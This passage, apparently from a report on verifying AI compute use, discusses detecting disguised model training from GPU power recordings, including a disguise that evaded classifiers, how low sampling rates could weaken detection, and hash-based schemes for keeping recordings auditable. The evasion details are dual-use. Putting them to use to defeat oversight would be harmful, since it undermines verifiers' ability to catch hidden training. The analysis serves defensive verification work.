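Gargiulo and Kulp's own results are the strongest argument against erasing recordings. In one of their disguises, the operator trained only a small set of added weights and filled the rest of the time with ordinary inference. The optimiser update took up about 1 per cent of each recording, too little to change the summary figures much. A classifier trained on three other disguises caught this one in only 48 to 88 per cent of cases.

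The researchers then added a rule that searched the recording itself for a short, deep dip in the current, and detection rose to between 98 and 100 per cent. A verifier would need to have kept the recordings, not just the 30 figures, to apply the new rule to past months and find training that the first classifier had missed.

Slow sampling might also weaken the rule. The rule checks how much of the signal in the dip lies below 10 kilohertz, to avoid mistaking an idle moment for an optimiser update. An idle GPU produces mostly noise at higher frequencies, including a tone at 500 kilohertz. At 38,000 measurements a second, the tone and nearly all of that noise would be missing, so the rule would need another way to recognise idling. Gargiulo and Kulp tested lower sampling rates only on undisguised work, so the small loss of accuracy does not show that a slow probe would work as well against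 someone trying to evade it.

Raw data also helps settle disputes. An alarm from Kimpson's monitor does not prove a violation, so an innocent customer would want inspectors to check the recording before accusing anyone. If someone later finds a fault in the monitor's settings, the verifier can correct it and recheck the old recordings.

But a recording that reveals none of the layers in a customer's model today might reveal them to a better recovery model in five years, and a thief could keep a stolen copy until then. Erasing recordings after a few weeks would limit this risk, but it would also prevent anyone from checking them for disguises that researchers discover later.

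However, the verifier does not have to hold the recordings. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme in which devices on the cables calculate a hash of the data entering and leaving a data centre. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor can later demand the original data, which goes to a special facility designed to check it without exposing it. The hash prevents the operator from substituting other data.

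The same idea could work for power recordings, although Cankaya and colleagues designed it for network traffic. The probe would send the verifier a hash of each five-second recording, and the operator would store the encrypted recording. Inspectors could ask for the recordings around an alarm, plus a few random ones to check that the operator had kept them. At Kimpson's rate of one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors who opened 30 seconds of data per alarm would see less than 0.1 per cent of an innocent customer's recordings.

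Storage would then be a practical limit. At two bytes per measurement, the full-speed probe produces about 1.7 terabytes per GPU per day, compared with 6.6 gigabytes at the reduced rate. This arrangement gives customers more control over who sees their data, but they could not have it erased quickly, because the operator would have to keep every recording for as long as the verifier might ask for it.
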